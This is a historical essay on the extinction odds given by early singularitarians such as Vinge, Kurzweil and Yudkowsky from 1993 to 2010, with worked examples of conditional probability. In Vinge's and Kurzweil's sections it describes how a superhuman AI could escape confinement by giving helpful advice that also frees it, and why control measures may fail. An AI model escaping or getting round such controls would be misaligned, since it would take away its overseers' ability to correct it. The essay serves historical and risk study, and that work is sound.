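# What the early singularitarians said about the chance that AI would end humanity, 1993 to 2010

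## Who were the early singularitarians, and what were they giving odds on?

The early singularitarians were a loose group of programmers, writers and researchers who believed, from the early 1990s onward, that technology would soon create minds more intelligent than any human. They called that moment the Singularity and thought the future after it would be hard or impossible to predict. A singularitarian expects the Singularity and tries to bring it about or shape it. Some hoped it would rescue humanity from war, disease and death, some feared it would kill everyone, and a few held both views, at different times or at once.

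Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a prize-winning science-fiction novelist, set out the standard version of the singularity idea in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA symposium. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and author, popularized it, above all with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist of artificial intelligence (AI), was seventeen when he wrote the first version of his essay "Staring into the Singularity" in November 1996, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, worked alongside Yudkowsky's circle and often argued with it. Michael Anissimov spent much of the 2000s explaining the subject to the public for the institute Yudkowsky helped found.

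### The intelligence explosion

The group's central argument came from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park on the German Enigma code. Virginia Tech's *In Memoriam* (2009) traces some of his later work, in Bayesian inference, to ideas from those years. Bayesian inference treats a probability as a degree of belief and revises it as evidence arrives.

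In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can. That machine could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". The engineer B. V. Bowden had said on television that nobody would bother to build a machine as intelligent as a man, because there was an easier, traditional way of making human brains. Good agreed that a machine of only ordinary intellect would be uneconomical, but he thought it fairly probable that if people could build one at all, they could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money.

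Luke Muehlhauser, who later ran Yudkowsky's institute, noted in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012) that by 1951 Turing already expected thinking machines to outstrip human powers and take control, and that Good described an intelligence explosion in 1959, before he named it.

Good judged it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and that it would be the last invention people need make. The century ended without one. He gave no odds on what would happen to people afterwards, but he made the good outcome conditional on the machine being "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He also put the machine's worth at a million times the economic value of John Maynard Keynes, though he was uncertain whether that worth would be positive or negative, and he mentioned in passing that the human race might become redundant.

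Good's paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. By 1998, according to the New Statesman (2023), he suspected that the word "survival" in that sentence should be replaced by "extinction". He thought international competition would prevent anyone from stopping the machines from taking over.

Vinge quoted Good at length in 1993 but complained that Good had not followed the argument to its most disturbing consequences. Vinge wrote that the kind of machine Good described would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. Besides AI, he listed three other routes to superhuman intelligence: computer networks that "wake up", people joined closely to computers, and biologically improved brains. A forecast about his Singularity is therefore not necessarily about AI.

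As the word spread, its meaning loosened further. Yudkowsky later sorted the talk into three schools: Accelerating Change, which includes Kurzweil's long curves of technical progress; the Event Horizon, which is Vinge's wall across the future; and the Intelligence Explosion, which was Good's idea and Yudkowsky's own starting point. In his 2005 book, Kurzweil also used "singularitarian" more loosely, for anyone who understands the Singularity and has reflected on what it means for their own life, whether or not they do anything about it.

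### The mailing lists and the Institute

Most of the conversation took place by email, and it began among the Extropians, who took their name from "extropy", a word coined to mean the opposite of entropy. Goertzel (2000), in *The Extropian Creed*, dated the movement to 1988, when the British philosopher Max More and a friend who wrote as T. O. Morrow published fifty copies of a magazine. An email list followed in 1991 and a conference in 1994. The Observer (1995) described programmers, philosophy graduates, scientists and libertarians crammed into an apartment in Culver City, California, all cheerful about having no limits. They wanted longer lives, molecular manufacturing and uploading (copying a human mind into a computer), and most wanted little or no government.

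Among these writers, the end of the human race could sound like good news. Goertzel retold a 1993 exchange in which the roboticist Hans Moravec said that people would be "left behind like the second stage of a rocket", and that what matters in the long run is what remains. Goertzel acknowledged that Moravec was playing devil's advocate. These writers could use "the end of humanity" to mean that everybody dies, that people give way to machine descendants, or that people choose to become something else. Vinge wrote in his abstract that the human era would end shortly after superhuman intelligence arrived, but in the essay he treated physical extinction as only one possibility.

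In April 1999, Yudkowsky announced a more practical forum than the Extropians list in *LIST: Singularitarians* (Yudkowsky, 1999). He relayed three complaints about the Extropians list: it had too little discussion of what to do now, nobody with the resources to do it, and too many poor posts. He wanted readers with "time, brains, influence, or money", and admitted that he would relax his standards for almost any curious millionaire. Singularitarians, he wrote, were interested in bringing about the Singularity as fast as possible. He barred several subjects, including ethics and whether a given future was desirable in principle, and sent people who wanted to argue about them back to the Extropians list. Members could discuss danger only if it affected an immediate choice.

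A second list, SL4, opened in February 2000. It was named for Shock Level Four, from a scale that Yudkowsky had devised for future technologies. In *Re: META: How many Transhumanist Moms and Dads?* he explained that the scale was meant to measure what a person could consider calmly; someone at level two, for example, could calmly contemplate exploring the galaxy. SL4 regularly discussed superintelligent AI and threats to human existence. Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, described it as a "topic focus" list as opposed to a "free speech" list, with moderation to match. SL4's chat page mentions considerable overlap with the people in the Extropian chat room.

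On July 27, 2000, Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel (later Sabine Atkins) founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit whose stated purpose was to build a self-improving AI with good intentions toward people. Goertzel credited the discussions on the 1999 list with leading to the Institute. He was its director of research from 2007 to 2010, and Anissimov became its advocacy director in 2004 and media director in 2009, according to Timelines. The Institute took its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in 2013.

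### What kind of number is a chance of extinction?

If someone in 1999 put the chance of human extinction at 20 percent, the figure was a subjective probability, a number for how strongly that person believed the claim. It could not be a measured frequency, because nobody has a sample of civilizations that built superhuman machines. It can also be read as betting odds of four to one against. Good relied on such probabilities throughout his career, and remarked in 1965 that statisticians who gave them a place in all practical reasoning were still a minority. He also raised the problem of "how to estimate the probabilities of events that have never occurred", though he was writing about how a machine might recall information.

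A single outcome cannot show whether such a number was right. If people are alive and well in 2100, that will fit a 1 percent forecast of doom somewhat better than a 20 percent forecast, but it will refute neither.

Many of the statements in this history are also conditional probabilities: the chance of one event given that another happens. To get the chance that both happen, one multiplies:

P(AI is built and kills everyone) = P(AI is built) × P(it kills everyone, given that it is built)

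Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 50 percent chance that someone builds superhuman AI this century, and a 40 percent chance that it kills everyone if they do. Her overall chance of death by AI is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20 percent. Omar puts the first chance at 80 percent and the second at 25 percent, so his overall chance is also 20 percent. If a laboratory switched on a superhuman AI tomorrow, and neither of them learned anything more about how dangerous it was, Ruth's overall chance would rise to 40 percent and Omar's to 25 percent.

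### Four different events

The quotations in this history attach odds, or words that stand in for odds, to four different events:

- humanity fails to survive the century's technologies taken together;
- humanity dies before superhuman AI arrives;
- superhuman AI kills humanity, given that its makers build it without special safeguards;
- one particular safe design succeeds.

The best-known proposal for a safe design was Friendly AI, Yudkowsky's name for a self-improving AI that has and keeps goals that are good for humanity. He described a version of it in the book-length *Creating Friendly AI* (2001).

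One person can give four quite different probabilities for these events without contradiction. Clara, an invented forecaster, assumes for simplicity that somebody will build superhuman AI this century unless humanity dies first. She gives a 10 percent chance to humanity dying first, from engineered disease, nanowar (war fought with nanotechnology) or grey goo (runaway self-copying nanomachines that destroy life). She thinks the builders are twice as likely to skip special safeguards as to use the safe design, so she splits the remaining 90 percent into 60 and 30. She gives an AI without safeguards an even chance of killing everyone, which adds 30 percentage points to the risk of extinction. She expects the safe design to work four times in five and everyone to die if it fails, which adds 6 more.

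| Event | Clara's figure |
|---|---|
| Humanity fails to survive the century's technologies | 10 + 30 + 6 = 46% |
| Humanity dies before superhuman AI arrives | 10% |
| Superhuman AI kills humanity, given no special safeguards | 50% |
| The safe design succeeds, given that someone builds it | 80% |

A journalist could make Clara look like an optimist by quoting her 10 percent. Her 80 percent is just as easy to misuse, since it applies only if someone builds the safe design. The chance that someone builds it and it works is 30 percent times 80 percent, or 24 percent. If she became convinced that every builder would use the safe design, her 46 percent would fall to 28 percent, and the other three entries would not change.

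The separation also matters for the argument over speed. Suppose that waiting until every builder adopts the safe design would double the danger of dying beforehand, from 10 percent to 20. Total risk would then be 20 percent plus a fifth of the remaining 80, or 36 percent. That is lower than the 46 percent Clara faces without the delay, so she should wait. But if the delay raised the danger of dying beforehand to 40 percent, the total would be 52 percent and she should hurry. Her opinion of AI is the same in both cases, so the choice depends on how dangerous she thinks the world is without it.

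### Where the statements are, and how far to trust them

The evidence consists of essays, books, archived mailing lists and memoirs. The essays and books are the easiest to find and date. Their writers had time to choose their words, define the event and give their reasons, and they expected strangers to hold them to what they wrote. They also had causes to promote, which may have made their tone more alarmed or more hopeful.

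The mailing lists are patchier. In *Re: is there an archive for the extropians?*, More (1996) said that no archive existed for the Extropians list's first five years and that the current one, as of August, was a couple of weeks old. Yudkowsky protested in 1999 that someone had thrown away part of humanity's heritage. More replied in *Re: Nextropians* that he had kept practically everything himself, but his collection was private. A commenter on *an interactive version of the extropians mailing list* pointed out a later gap of about a year and a half between the end of the older archive and the start of the newer one. If a well-known figure seems to have offered no odds in 1993, the message may be missing.

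The surviving messages can be franker than print. More wrote in *Re: History/archive of list* (1996) that the early Extropians list was kept private partly so that people could speak without word getting back to an employer. On the 1999 list, Yudkowsky asked members to treat any post not marked public as semi-confidential, and not even to discuss its ideas with friends. A number in such a message is good evidence of what its writer was prepared to say to friends that day, but weaker evidence of a settled view, because people were answering one another quickly and seldom said which of the four events they meant. Frank messages could also be incomplete. In his signature on the announcement, Yudkowsky warned readers that, unless he specified otherwise, he was not telling them everything he thought he knew.

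Yudkowsky later declared everything he had produced in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete", which covers his most enthusiastic essays as well as his posts. Those texts show what he believed when he wrote them, but they aren't reliable evidence of his opinion in 2010.

Memoirs need the most care. In *my recollection of how this all got started*, a former member of both lists remembered a long argument on SL4 over whether human-level AI was safe or dangerous by default, in which Yudkowsky argued that it was dangerous. The memoirist gives no date for the argument and concedes that parts of the story are hazy. Yudkowsky was recruiting people to reach the Singularity as fast as possible in April 1999, ten months before SL4 opened, so dated messages are needed to establish when he changed sides.

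## How likely did Vernor Vinge think human extinction was?

Vinge never put a number on the chance of human extinction and described the danger only in words and comparisons. He thought superhuman intelligence would probably arrive between 2005 and 2030 and might kill everyone. He came closest to a verdict around 2011, when he told Richard Marshall in an interview in *Time Will Tell* that the Singularity would probably be very good for humanity, and that if something did go wrong, it was more likely to be some other disaster.

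### The argument of 1993

Three of Vinge's four routes to superhuman intelligence (all but the biological one) depend on better hardware, and hardware had improved steadily for decades. Vinge extended that trend and concluded that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive within thirty years. Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been making similar claims for the previous thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

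Vinge allowed that the Singularity might never happen. At a workshop in August 1992, most participants thought that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. A few suspected that single neurons compute far more than people assumed, in which case 1992 computers could be short by a factor of ten billion. Vinge thought that if they were right, hardware progress would level off and superhuman intelligence would never emerge.

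Vinge thought that if the Singularity was possible, nobody could prevent it. He argued that every advance in automation gives its owner an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a government that banned the work would only ensure that someone else got there first. He thought the work would continue even if every government in the world was in deadly fear of the result.

Vinge and the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler both expected superhuman machines, but they disagreed about whether people could confine them. Drexler thought people could, and that they could then examine what the machines produced and use it safely. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in their own homes by jailers who thought a million times more slowly than they did. A prisoner could plan for four years while about two minutes passed for the jailers, and would eventually offer helpful advice that also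 allowed the prisoner to escape. This was the easier case, a mind like a person's but faster, which Vinge called weak superhumanity. Strong superhumanity would be a better kind of mind. He illustrated the difference with a dog's mind, which he doubted would ever reach a human insight even if it ran at high speed for a thousand years.

The other way to confine a machine is to build rules into it, like Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. Vinge objected that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than one without them, so competition would lead people to favor the more dangerous model. He didn't discuss what would happen if one builder was so far ahead that it had no competitors, or if good behavior reduced a machine's ability only slightly.

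Having ruled out prevention and confinement, Vinge asked how bad things could get, and answered "pretty bad". "The physical extinction of the human race is one possibility," he wrote, and perhaps not the scariest. He set several others beside it:

- governments decide that they no longer need citizens, a thought he borrowed from Drexler's remarks on nanotechnology;
- superhuman beings treat people in some of the ways that people treat animals, though he found the cruder physical abuses implausible;
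- minds equal to a human's exist only as parts of larger systems, some of them doing nothing but processing signals;
- humanlike minds exist, but with a dedication so one-sided that in 1993 it would have put them in a mental hospital.

Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, the version for the magazine Whole Earth Review, left out the abstract but kept extinction on the list.

Vinge also described the best outcome he could hope for, in which people would become their own successors, those who stayed unaltered would be safe and well treated, and death would be optional. Even then, a mind that lived indefinitely would have to keep growing, until it felt little kinship with the person it had started as. He remarked that from one angle this looked a lot like his worst case. His best case would also end the human era without killing anyone. Vinge mentioned the end of the human era in the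 abstract and then immediately asked whether people could guide events so that they survived.

### A date without odds

Vinge's date window for greater-than-human intelligence implies a probability. If he was surprised only by things he had given less than a 10 percent chance, and he meant that a date before the window and a date after it would each surprise him, then he was more than 80 percent sure that it would arrive between 2005 and 2030. He gave no similar indication of how likely he thought humanity was to survive.

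Vinge may not have been able to estimate how likely extinction was. He had a hardware trend to support his date for the arrival of superhuman intelligence, but only analogies for what came afterwards. He wrote that science-fiction writers had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". If nobody can know anything about the world after that point, that includes how likely people are to be alive in it.

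Other futurists debated that claim in 1998. The economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on the idea for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson 1998). Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and for two weeks in September anyone could join in on the Extropians list. Hanson thought the goldfish was a bad model for human ignorance because a goldfish can't understand anything abstract, whereas people can reason about minds quite unlike their own.

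The physicist Michael Nielsen pointed out that a prediction needn't be certain. Before the American election of 1996, nobody knew that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but anyone who followed the news could tell that Clinton was much more likely to win. Nielsen thought people could make rougher judgments of the same kind about a world dominated by machines. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a superintelligence would have its makers' values unless they made a serious mistake, so anyone who knew what the makers wanted would know something about the outcome. He added that if the outcome were completely unknowable, nobody would have a reason to try to steer toward a good one.

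Hal Finney, a programmer, gave the example of a butterfly that knows nothing of human society but escapes most people who want to catch it by avoiding large animals. Similarly, people could understand almost nothing of a superhuman mind's thinking and still judge whether they were likely to survive its arrival. They would need some idea of whether it would want things that conflicted with human life, and whether anyone could stop it. Vinge had answered the second question in 1993, when he argued that such a mind could not be confined.

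Butterflies evolved their caution over a very long history of being eaten, but nobody has any experience of superhuman minds, so an estimate of human survival might be poor or cover a wide range. People still have to act on something, and Bostrom later argued in *Existential Risks* that decisions must rest on the best subjective estimate available. He gave the example of the first atomic explosion, which some people feared would ignite the atmosphere. This was physically impossible, but it was a risk given what people knew at the time.

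In his replies, Vinge said that his intuition still favored the strong claim, but he was ready to defend a milder one, that superhuman minds would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. He had come to think that the self-aware part of such a mind might be no deeper than a person's, with extraordinarily good intuition underneath. In *Singularity*, a message to the list, Hanson (1998) was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable". Vinge also wrote that his Singularity did not rule out the destruction of humanity as a side effect.

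Vinge softened his claim about the wall and still gave no odds of extinction, so the wall can't fully explain their absence. In mid-September 1998, after remarking that it would be foolish to bet, he told the list which courses he thought most probable. He ranked a very hard takeoff first, meaning an intelligence explosion too fast for people to correct, which would arise from vast networks of small computers. He ranked no Singularity at all second, because software would grow too complex to manage. Amplified human intelligence tied for third with a gentle merger of humanity and its machines into one superorganism. He did not rank the chances that people would survive any of these courses.

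His method is a better explanation. Vinge liked to think in scenarios, which he used to look for warning signs and safe strategies. He cautioned that his scenarios were not consistent with one another. Someone who works this way needs to know that extinction is plausible, but does not have to decide whether the chance is 5 percent or 50 percent.

### Hopes for a gentler start

In 1993 Vinge wrote that people could make the result of the Singularity less hostile by choosing the initial conditions. He compared the Singularity to an avalanche, which nobody can stop but something small sets off, and said it might not be clear which nudge was the right one.

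Vinge's main candidate for a safer approach was intelligence amplification, which means using computers to make people more intelligent instead of building a separate mind. He expected it to be much easier than pure AI, since the human brain already solves the hardest design problems. His proposals included chess tournaments for teams of people and computers, and better use of the Internet as a tool for collective thought. He had hoped to show that this approach was clearly safer, but admitted that he hadn't. He thought that amplifying a few individuals would create "a rather sinister elite", and that because humans evolved through millions of years of deadly competition, a machine built from scratch might be kinder than an amplified person.

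In comments from 2003, included in a reprint of *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013), Vinge contrasted a hard takeoff of a few hundred hours with a soft one lasting decades, or perhaps more than a century. Planning would be more useful in a soft takeoff, when people would have time to plan and experiment. He thought the most nightmarish hard takeoff would come from an arms race, with two states running rival projects for superhuman power and taking greater and greater chances in the last few hours. In 1998 he had called such an arms race one of the few really deadly developments, and said it might be "a real extinction event".

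In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge (2005) said amplification could help researchers keep up as the Singularity approached and, together with the Internet, bring in large numbers of thoughtful people to watch and advise. His friend Mike Gannis objected that people would bring their inherited tendency to violence with them. Vinge accepted the point, and suggested encouraging public research and sharing the benefits as widely as possible. In notes for a July 2010 talk, Vinge (2010) still thought that extreme amplification would not be especially safe if it came abruptly. But he had found another reason for hope. Disasters can happen to any being, so superhuman machines might want to keep ordinary humans around as a backup, though a few thousand people in a reserve would presumably be enough.

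Most of these hopes depend on a slow transition, but in 1998 Vinge expected a superfast one, and in 2005 he found it very difficult to be optimistic about a hard takeoff. Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge's Latest Ideas About the Singularity* quoted a later essay in which he imagined a research group whose experiment succeeds and transforms the world in hours. He sounded less pessimistic when he told Marshall that the Internet route could plausibly lead to a soft takeoff, and that the other routes might go either way, perhaps depending on whether there was an arms race.

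### AI compared with nuclear war

Much of what Vinge said about danger in later years was about bombs. *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007), his notes for a talk that February, sketched three futures in which computers never wake up. In the first, states return to the Cold War strategy of mutual assured destruction. In the second, humanity enjoys a long golden age. In the third, which he found much more plausible than the golden age, civilization repeatedly collapses and recovers. He warned that the worst collapse could probably kill everyone on Earth, and he thought self-sufficient settlements in space were humanity's best hope for long-term survival.

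In the same notes he called the Singularity "the most likely non-catastrophic outcome" for the near future. The phrase ranks the Singularity above other futures without a catastrophe, but leaves open how likely a catastrophe is. Someone who gave catastrophe a 60 percent chance, the Singularity 30 percent and stagnation 10 percent could say the same thing. When he used almost the same words in 2005, he immediately added that the Singularity itself could be catastrophic.

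Vinge came closer to comparing AI with other threats in interviews. In Reason's *Superhuman Imagination*, he called nuclear war between states the most likely existential threat. He recalled that between 1970 and 1990 governments might have used tens of thousands of warheads within days, and said that a return to that standoff, combined with water shortages and climate change, could kill off civilization and perhaps the human race. But the interviewer had asked what might prevent the Singularity, so Vinge was not necessarily comparing nuclear war with AI. He agreed when the interviewer observed that a happy Singularity didn't seem guaranteed.

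Vinge told Marshall that disasters related to the Singularity were possible but "not the most likely bad things that could happen to the Human race". He also thought the Singularity would probably be very good, which puts the chance of a very good result above one half. The remaining probability covers extinction, the lesser evils on his 1993 list and merely disappointing outcomes, and he never estimated them separately.

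The possibility of nuclear war also led Vinge to qualify his forecast of the Singularity's date. In 1998 he agreed with another commenter that such destruction would probably do little to slow technical progress. He later told Marshall that he should have said in 1993 that an unrelated disaster, such as a large nuclear war, could stop it. In *A Chat with Vernor Vinge*, Ottinger (2011) asked whether he still expected the Singularity within twenty or thirty years. Vinge kept 2030 as his outer limit, saying he would be surprised if it hadn't happened by then, barring catastrophes such as world nuclear war.

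## What odds did Ray Kurzweil give, and why did he sound so much less worried?

Ray Kurzweil gave humanity a better than even chance of surviving the technologies of the twenty-first century, which allows for a risk of almost one half. The public still knew him as the optimist on the subject. He was hopeful despite that risk because he expected people to merge with their machines instead of competing with them. He also believed that a broad attempt to halt the technology would make disaster more likely.

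### A better than even chance

Kurzweil gave humanity a "better than even chance of making it through". His estimate became well known through Bill Joy, a cofounder of Sun Microsystems, who quoted it in *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay for Wired magazine (Joy, 2000). When the two met in autumn 1998, Kurzweil gave Joy part of his forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which described a future in which people would come close to immortality by becoming one with robots. Joy felt sure that Kurzweil was understating the chance of a bad outcome. In the essay, Joy asked how likely humanity was to die out from nuclear weapons, genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, but gave no number of his own. He also quoted Kurzweil's remark that he had "always been accused of being an optimist".

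The words come from the book's epilogue, where Kurzweil was discussing inhabited planets in general. He thought that any species that invents computers will eventually merge with them, unless it destroys itself first. He said this could happen through nuclear war, nanomachines that keep copying themselves, robots that turn on their makers, engineered diseases, or software viruses, which become deadly once minds run on computers. He gave a planet in Earth's position a better than even chance of surviving.

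The figure therefore covers all of these dangers at once and doesn't show how dangerous Kurzweil thought AI was. Someone who feared only engineered disease could have given the same odds as someone who feared only robots.

Kurzweil also counted a complete merger of people and machines as survival. Joy thought a person downloaded into a machine would probably not be human in any sense people now understand, so the two men could have looked at the same future and disagreed about whether humanity had survived. Joy also complained that the estimate left out the many horrible outcomes that fall short of extinction.

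"Better than even" means only that Kurzweil put the chance of survival above 50 percent. He could have meant 51 percent or 90 percent, though he would probably have chosen a stronger phrase for 90. He published no calculation behind the estimate. He gave it in a book for general readers, whereas Yudkowsky, who was also giving odds in 1999 and 2000, gave his to fellow enthusiasts.

Kurzweil's reputation for optimism came partly from what he left out of an early book. When he wrote *The Age of Intelligent Machines* in the mid-1980s, he was already deeply worried that people with ordinary laboratory skills could engineer new diseases, but he left the subject out because he did not want to give anyone ideas. Critics then complained that he had ignored the pitfalls of technology, which he thought was reasonable.

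### John Leslie's 30 percent

Joy set Kurzweil's estimate beside one by the philosopher John Leslie, who wrote *The End of the World*, a 1996 book on human extinction. Leslie put the risk of extinction at 30 percent or more. The two estimates are compatible, although Leslie's sounds gloomier. He gave a minimum for extinction and Kurzweil gave a minimum for survival, so anyone who thought the risk was 40 percent could have agreed with both.

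The figures may not cover the same length of time, however. Kurzweil was writing about a planet's "pivotal century", while Joy gave no period for Leslie's figure. That could make a large difference, since a 30 percent risk spread evenly over five centuries is only about 7 percent per century.

Leslie also thought his figure might need raising. Joy explained in a note that it would be substantially higher for anyone who accepted the doomsday argument, which Leslie credited to Brandon Carter. According to this argument, people should hesitate to believe that they are exceptionally early among all the humans who will ever live. It can revise an estimate of risk but can't produce one by itself. Suppose humanity will either die out soon, after a total of 200 billion births, or last long enough for 2 trillion. A human picked at random is ten times as likely to be the hundred-billionth if the total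 is 200 billion. Someone who began with a 30 percent chance of early extinction, or odds of 3 to 7, would multiply those odds by ten to get 30 to 7, or about 81 percent. The weak point is the assumption that a person alive today counts as a random pick from all humans, past and future.

### Merging with the machines

Joy found the roboticist Hans Moravec even more alarming than Kurzweil. Moravec compared people to the marsupials of South America, most of which died out within a few thousand years after a land bridge let in slightly more efficient mammals from the north. He argued that in a completely free market, robot industries would bid up the price of matter and energy until biological humans could no longer afford to live. He thought governments could postpone this, perhaps for a long while, by making the robots support the human population.

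Kurzweil expected no such contest because he did not think there would be two sides. People already had implants for deafness and Parkinson's disease. He expected them to replace failing memory next, then extend their reasoning, and finally move their whole minds into better hardware. He thought each step would be attractive enough that few would refuse it. Joy took his worries to Danny Hillis, a supercomputer designer, who similarly told him that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them.

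Kurzweil sounded less worried partly because he defined "human" broadly. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he classed any machine intelligence that grows out of human civilization as human. By that definition, humanity would survive even if machines displaced every biological person, an outcome most people would call extinction.

His better argument is that people will choose the changes and remain themselves throughout, but a puzzle in the same book makes this less certain. Kurzweil thought that if someone copied him and destroyed the original, he would be dead, however convincing the copy was. He reasoned that replacing his brain one small piece at a time would also end him, because the result would be the same as copying it. But he noted that the body constantly replaces its own material anyway, and he left open whether he was always turning into someone else.

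The merger would also have to happen before anyone built a superhuman AI. If a laboratory built one while brain implants were still a treatment for deafness, people would not yet have merged with machines. Kurzweil's scenario therefore requires a slower start than the hard takeoff that Vinge thought most probable in 1998.

### A race between weapons and defences

Kurzweil expected defences to improve along with the dangers. "This is a race, and there is no alternative," he said in CIO's *Promise and Peril of the 21st Century* (2003). He urged Congress to spend tens of billions of dollars a year on those defences.

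In his 2005 book, Kurzweil described the race between dangers and defences in stages. Engineered viruses were the most urgent danger, and would remain so until nanomachines in the bloodstream made protection fully effective in the 2020s. Nanomachines would then be a greater danger, until strong AI (AI at the human level and beyond) could contain them. Strong AI would then be the greatest danger of all, and he offered no further technology to defend against it.

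He worked out how little time the defenders might have against grey goo:

- Living things on Earth contain roughly 10⁴⁵ carbon atoms, and one nanomachine would need about 10⁶, so a runaway population would have to reach 10³⁹ to consume them all.
- A population that starts with one machine and keeps doubling gets there in about 130 doublings. At 100 seconds each, that is about three and a half hours.
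- Nanomachines travel slowly, so in practice the destruction would probably take weeks to circle the globe.
- An attacker could get around this by first spreading the machines thinly and secretly, until they had used one carbon atom in every 10¹⁵. They would then need only about fifty more doublings, or roughly ninety minutes.

If either starting number were wrong by a factor of a thousand, the result of three and a half hours would change by only about seventeen minutes.

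Nobody could invent a defence in ninety minutes, so Kurzweil wanted one in place beforehand. He proposed an immune system for the planet, made of nanomachines that hunt down other nanomachines. Joy had already objected to Drexler's earlier version of this idea, fearing that the shield would attack the living world, as an immune system can attack the body. He thought shields in general would be at least as dangerous as the things they kept out. Kurzweil replied that people sensibly accept the risk of autoimmune disease, because without an immune system they would die within weeks. But a planetary autoimmune disease could kill everybody rather than one patient. Kurzweil raised a related problem himself, in an imaginary conversation in the 2005 book. Charles Darwin asks what would happen if a hacker told the defending machines to copy themselves without end, and Kurzweil answers that people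 will have to be careful about that.

His main evidence that defenders could keep up was the history of computer viruses. In *Promise and Peril*, a published reply to Joy, Kurzweil (2000) recalled early fears that viruses would destroy the networks they infected. Instead, programmers developed defences, and the damage came to much less than a tenth of one percent of the benefit of computers and networks. Kurzweil thought his case was stronger, not weaker, because computer viruses rarely kill anyone. He argued that more people are willing to write viruses that are not deadly, and that the response is more relaxed than it would be against something lethal.

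This does not address whether people would survive their mistakes and be able to learn from them. Programmers built their defences against computer viruses by reacting to one outbreak after another, which worked because they survived each one and could try again. Kurzweil agreed in 2005 that nobody can rely on trial and error when a single failure could end the human race. He was also less confident about biology than about software, because regulation slowed the development of new medicines.

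SARS, the respiratory disease that spread around the world in 2003, was a closer comparison, since it killed an estimated 14 to 20 percent of the people who caught it. Scientists sequenced the virus within 31 days of the outbreak, and health authorities contained it with new tests and old-fashioned quarantine. But nobody had designed SARS to spread, and Kurzweil warned that an engineered virus could spread more easily, stay hidden for longer and kill nearly everyone it infected.

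### Joy's remedy, and two replies

Joy thought the only realistic answer was what he called relinquishment, in which people would stop developing the most dangerous technologies and stop pursuing certain kinds of knowledge. His model was the American decision to give up biological weapons, followed by international treaties against biological and chemical ones. He admitted that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, which companies were developing for profit, would be harder to inspect, and that people would lose some privacy and freedom to the inspections.

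Kurzweil shared Joy's fears, and even defended him in debates with people who thought the technologies were impossible. But he objected to giving up whole fields. He argued that a ban on nanotechnology would have to cover a huge number of separate projects, because the field is where miniaturization eventually leads. A ban would deny people treatments for cancer and other diseases. It would also drive the work underground, where terrorists and other irresponsible people would be the only experts. In 2005 he added that only a worldwide totalitarian government could enforce such a ban, and that even then the ban would probably fail.

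Kurzweil supported narrower limits, which he called fine-grained relinquishment. One was a proposal from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had cofounded, that engineers agree not to build anything that can copy itself in the natural environment. Another was Ralph Merkle's "broadcast architecture", in which a machine has to get the instructions for copying itself from a secure central computer instead of carrying them.

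By 2005 Joy and Kurzweil held similar views. Joy told Kurzweil that he had never meant to ban broad fields, and suggested banning only self-copying nanotechnology. Kurzweil thought this reasonable, with exceptions for space probes and the planetary immune system. The immune system is a large exception, since it could eventually fill the natural world with self-copying machines.

Kurzweil and Joy disagreed about whether a ban would make the world safer than continuing without one, and neither put numbers on that comparison. Kurzweil's "better than even" applies to the future he expected, and he never said what the odds would be if governments followed Joy's advice.

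In Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), the Extropian philosopher Max More rated the chance that a worldwide ban, or relinquishment, would succeed as "practically zero". He argued that governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are terrifying and fairly easy to detect, and that six billion people would not give up technologies that promised them health and wealth. He thought the danger would rise frighteningly if responsible countries alone gave them up. He took runaway AI seriously and considered genetic engineering insignificant by comparison, although he remarked that AI seemed to get further away with every step toward it. He wanted people to absorb the machines' abilities so quickly that people and machines never became opponents, and he found Kurzweil's future more plausible than Moravec's.

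More also disagreed with Joy about what was worth protecting, which better estimates of the odds could not have settled. He called aging and death a "serial extinction" that takes people one at a time, and said any delay in medicine would prolong it. He added that even if relinquishment improved humanity's chances, it would not necessarily be the right choice, because he found mere survival an inadequate goal.

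### Defence against something more intelligent

Kurzweil's examples of successful defence, such as the defence against computer viruses, all involve threats that cannot think. A hostile superhuman AI would study the people trying to stop it and would be more capable than they are. This is the most serious objection to his argument from defence, and he conceded much of it.

In 2005 Kurzweil wrote that intelligence is inherently impossible to control and that there would be no absolute protection against strong AI. He thought Merkle's broadcast architecture would be useless against it, because the architecture works only on machines too simple to find a way around it. He cited Yudkowsky's warning that the builders of a self-improving AI must get it right the first time. He considered proposals for Friendly AI useful for discussion, but thought nobody could yet guarantee that an AI would have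 human values. The people around the Singularity Institute shared many of these premises but were more pessimistic.

Kurzweil replied that companies would develop AI in small steps, each of which would have to win customers, so the market would favor machines that served people's values. By the time AI was far more intelligent than an unaided human, it would be part of the economy and of people's own brains, and would reflect their values "because it will be us". He therefore thought the best preparation was to encourage liberty, tolerance and respect for knowledge in society now. He admitted that this strategy was vague and not foolproof.

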